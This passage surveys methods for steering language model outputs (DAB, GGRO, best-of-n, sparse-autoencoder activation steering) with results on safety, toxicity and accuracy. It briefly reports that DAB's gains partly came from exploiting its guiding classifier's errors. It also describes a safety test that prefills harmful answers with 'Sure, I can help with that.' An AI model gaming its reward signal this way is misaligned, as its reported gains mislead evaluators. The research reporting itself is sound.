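DAB always takes the highest-scoring token when it rewrites, which lowers perplexity whether or not the text is better. Repetitive loops do not explain the low perplexity, because the rate of repeated three-word sequences was only 0.4% for sentiment. The classifier that guided DAB gave its text a 99% probability of positive sentiment, ten points higher than the outside classifier in the table did, so some of the apparent control came from exploiting that classifier's errors. DAB generated about 23 tokens per second, compared with about 9.5 for BOLT, because it computes the gradient only for the finished draft instead of tracing it back through every step of writing.

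GGRO, the method that Lin and Zhang built on this idea, uses a large reward model and intervenes only where the base model is uncertain. The next table shows their main comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The safety test uses harmful requests with the start of the answer already written as "Sure, I can help with that." Chunk-level beam search is similar to blockwise controlled decoding but keeps six partial answers at a time. The times are for 100 prompts.

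| Method | Harmful answers | Helpfulness (1–10) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes, short dialogue | Minutes, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | – | – |
| ARGS (every token) | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% | 212 | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 201 | 1,293 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 8.39 | 51.2% | 327 | 1,860 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 252 | 367 |

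ARGS, the token-level method, took about as long as best-of-64 and did worse on all three quality measures. GGRO's clearest advantage was in safety, and it was about as helpful as best-of-64. In direct comparisons scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GGRO's answers won 45.3% of the time and best-of-64's won 44.7%.

Lin and Zhang also ran GGRO without gradients, which makes it a form of blockwise best-of-n. The share of harmful answers rose from 26% to 38%, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about one point, which is close to the normal variation between runs. Gradients may help most when good continuations are rare. For example, few of the base model's continuations are refusals after "Sure, I can help with that", but inserting a single word such as "However" could make a refusal much more likely.

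GGRO's effect on fluency is less certain, because Lin and Zhang didn't measure perplexity or collect fluency ratings. In the safety setting, nearly one token in ten came from the gradient. They found that GGRO had to choose these tokens strictly. When it drew them at random in proportion to their gradient scores, it often inserted incoherent ones, and accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 95% to 89%.

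### Subtracting a concept from the activations

Activation steering alters the model's internal state and lets the model compute its own logits from there, so it might produce more natural text than changing the logits directly. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested activation steering as a way to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024.

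They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a list of thousands. Ideally, each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. Goyal and colleagues fed in a string of insults and obscenities, noted which directions responded, and discarded those that had nothing to do with toxicity. To steer the model, they subtracted a toxic direction **v** from the activations **x**:

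$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \alpha\, a_{\max}\, \mathbf{v}$$

Here a_max is that direction's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data, and α is a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Like other activation strengths, α can't be converted to λ.

GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of 250 continuations for each setting. When Goyal and colleagues steered every token, nearly all of GPT-2's text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Its toxicity fell almost to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5, but the text was too incoherent for this to count as a success. Gemma's toxicity also fell sharply, to 0.11 at the highest strength, and its text stayed about as coherent as before. The exception was a variant that steered the whole text whenever any token triggered a toxic direction. At a strength of 2.5 in a late layer, it made noticeably more of Gemma's text incoherent.

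Gemma may tolerate steering better because it is larger or because its autoencoder is a different type, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. The same value of α may also disturb the two models to different degrees, since a_max can be large or small compared with the rest of the activations. With GPT-2, steering only the tokens or texts that triggered a toxic direction preserved more fluency but removed less toxicity, much like the position-dependent weights in CAT-PAW.

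Standard benchmark scores showed little of the damage. Even at a strength of 2.5, GPT-2's largest drop on any of seven benchmarks was about 6%. These benchmarks mostly compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, so a model can score as well as before even if it can no longer write a sentence. GPT-2 Small also does poorly on many of them without steering, so its scores have little room to fall.

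### Training and prompting

Prompting is the simplest method to try, and it is easy to combine with steering. SyRuP, for instance, improved instruction-tuned models that already had the relevant instructions in their prompts. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, strong activation steering reduced toxicity more than a prompt, ordinary fine-tuning or DPO did. This was a real advantage with Gemma, because its text stayed coherent.

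After further training, a model writes at its normal speed. Training can also preserve fluency well, as the low perplexities of PPO and Quark suggest, although a flawed reward can harm training just as it harms decoding. In the table from Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, GRPO matched sequential Monte Carlo on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B while using a small fraction of the computation per answer. It did far worse on code, but it had been trained on mathematics, while the Monte Carlo method had a reward for code.

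Better training can also reduce the need for steering. Lin and Zhang repeated the safety test with 100 requests on Qwen3-8B, a more recent model. Without steering, it gave harmful answers to 25%, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GGRO. Steering still helped, as GGRO reduced this to 11%. Best-of-64 reduced it to 14%, a difference of only three answers.

Wang and colleagues found that training can make steering more effective. Llama-3.1-8B solved 1.7% of MATH500 problems before any instruction training, and energy-based decoding raised this to only 2.4%. After fine-tuning on 10,000 question-and-answer examples, the model solved 4.6% by itself and 15.0% with energy-based decoding, because well-formed solutions had become common enough for the reward model to select. On code, however, energy-based decoding scored slightly higher with the original model (47.6%) than with the fine-tuned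 one (45.5%). Nearly all these comparisons involve open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models most people use.

Whether to steer or train depends partly on the number of answers needed. Suppose training takes as much computation as generating a million ordinary answers. Energy-based decoding, which takes roughly ten times the usual computation per answer on exam questions, would add more computation than training after about 110,000 answers. A small token-level guide such as RAD, which adds 3% with LLaMA 65B, would reach that point after about 33 million. Compute-heavy resampling therefore makes most sense for a limited number of difficult problems, especially if a program can check the answers.

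Steering is also useful when the goal changes from one request to the next. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for safety with one for length and could change the balance between them at any time, whereas PPO would have needed a new training run for every combination. Steering is also possible when a developer can see a model's logits but can't change its parameters. If the logits are hidden too, best-of-n still works because it needs only the finished text.
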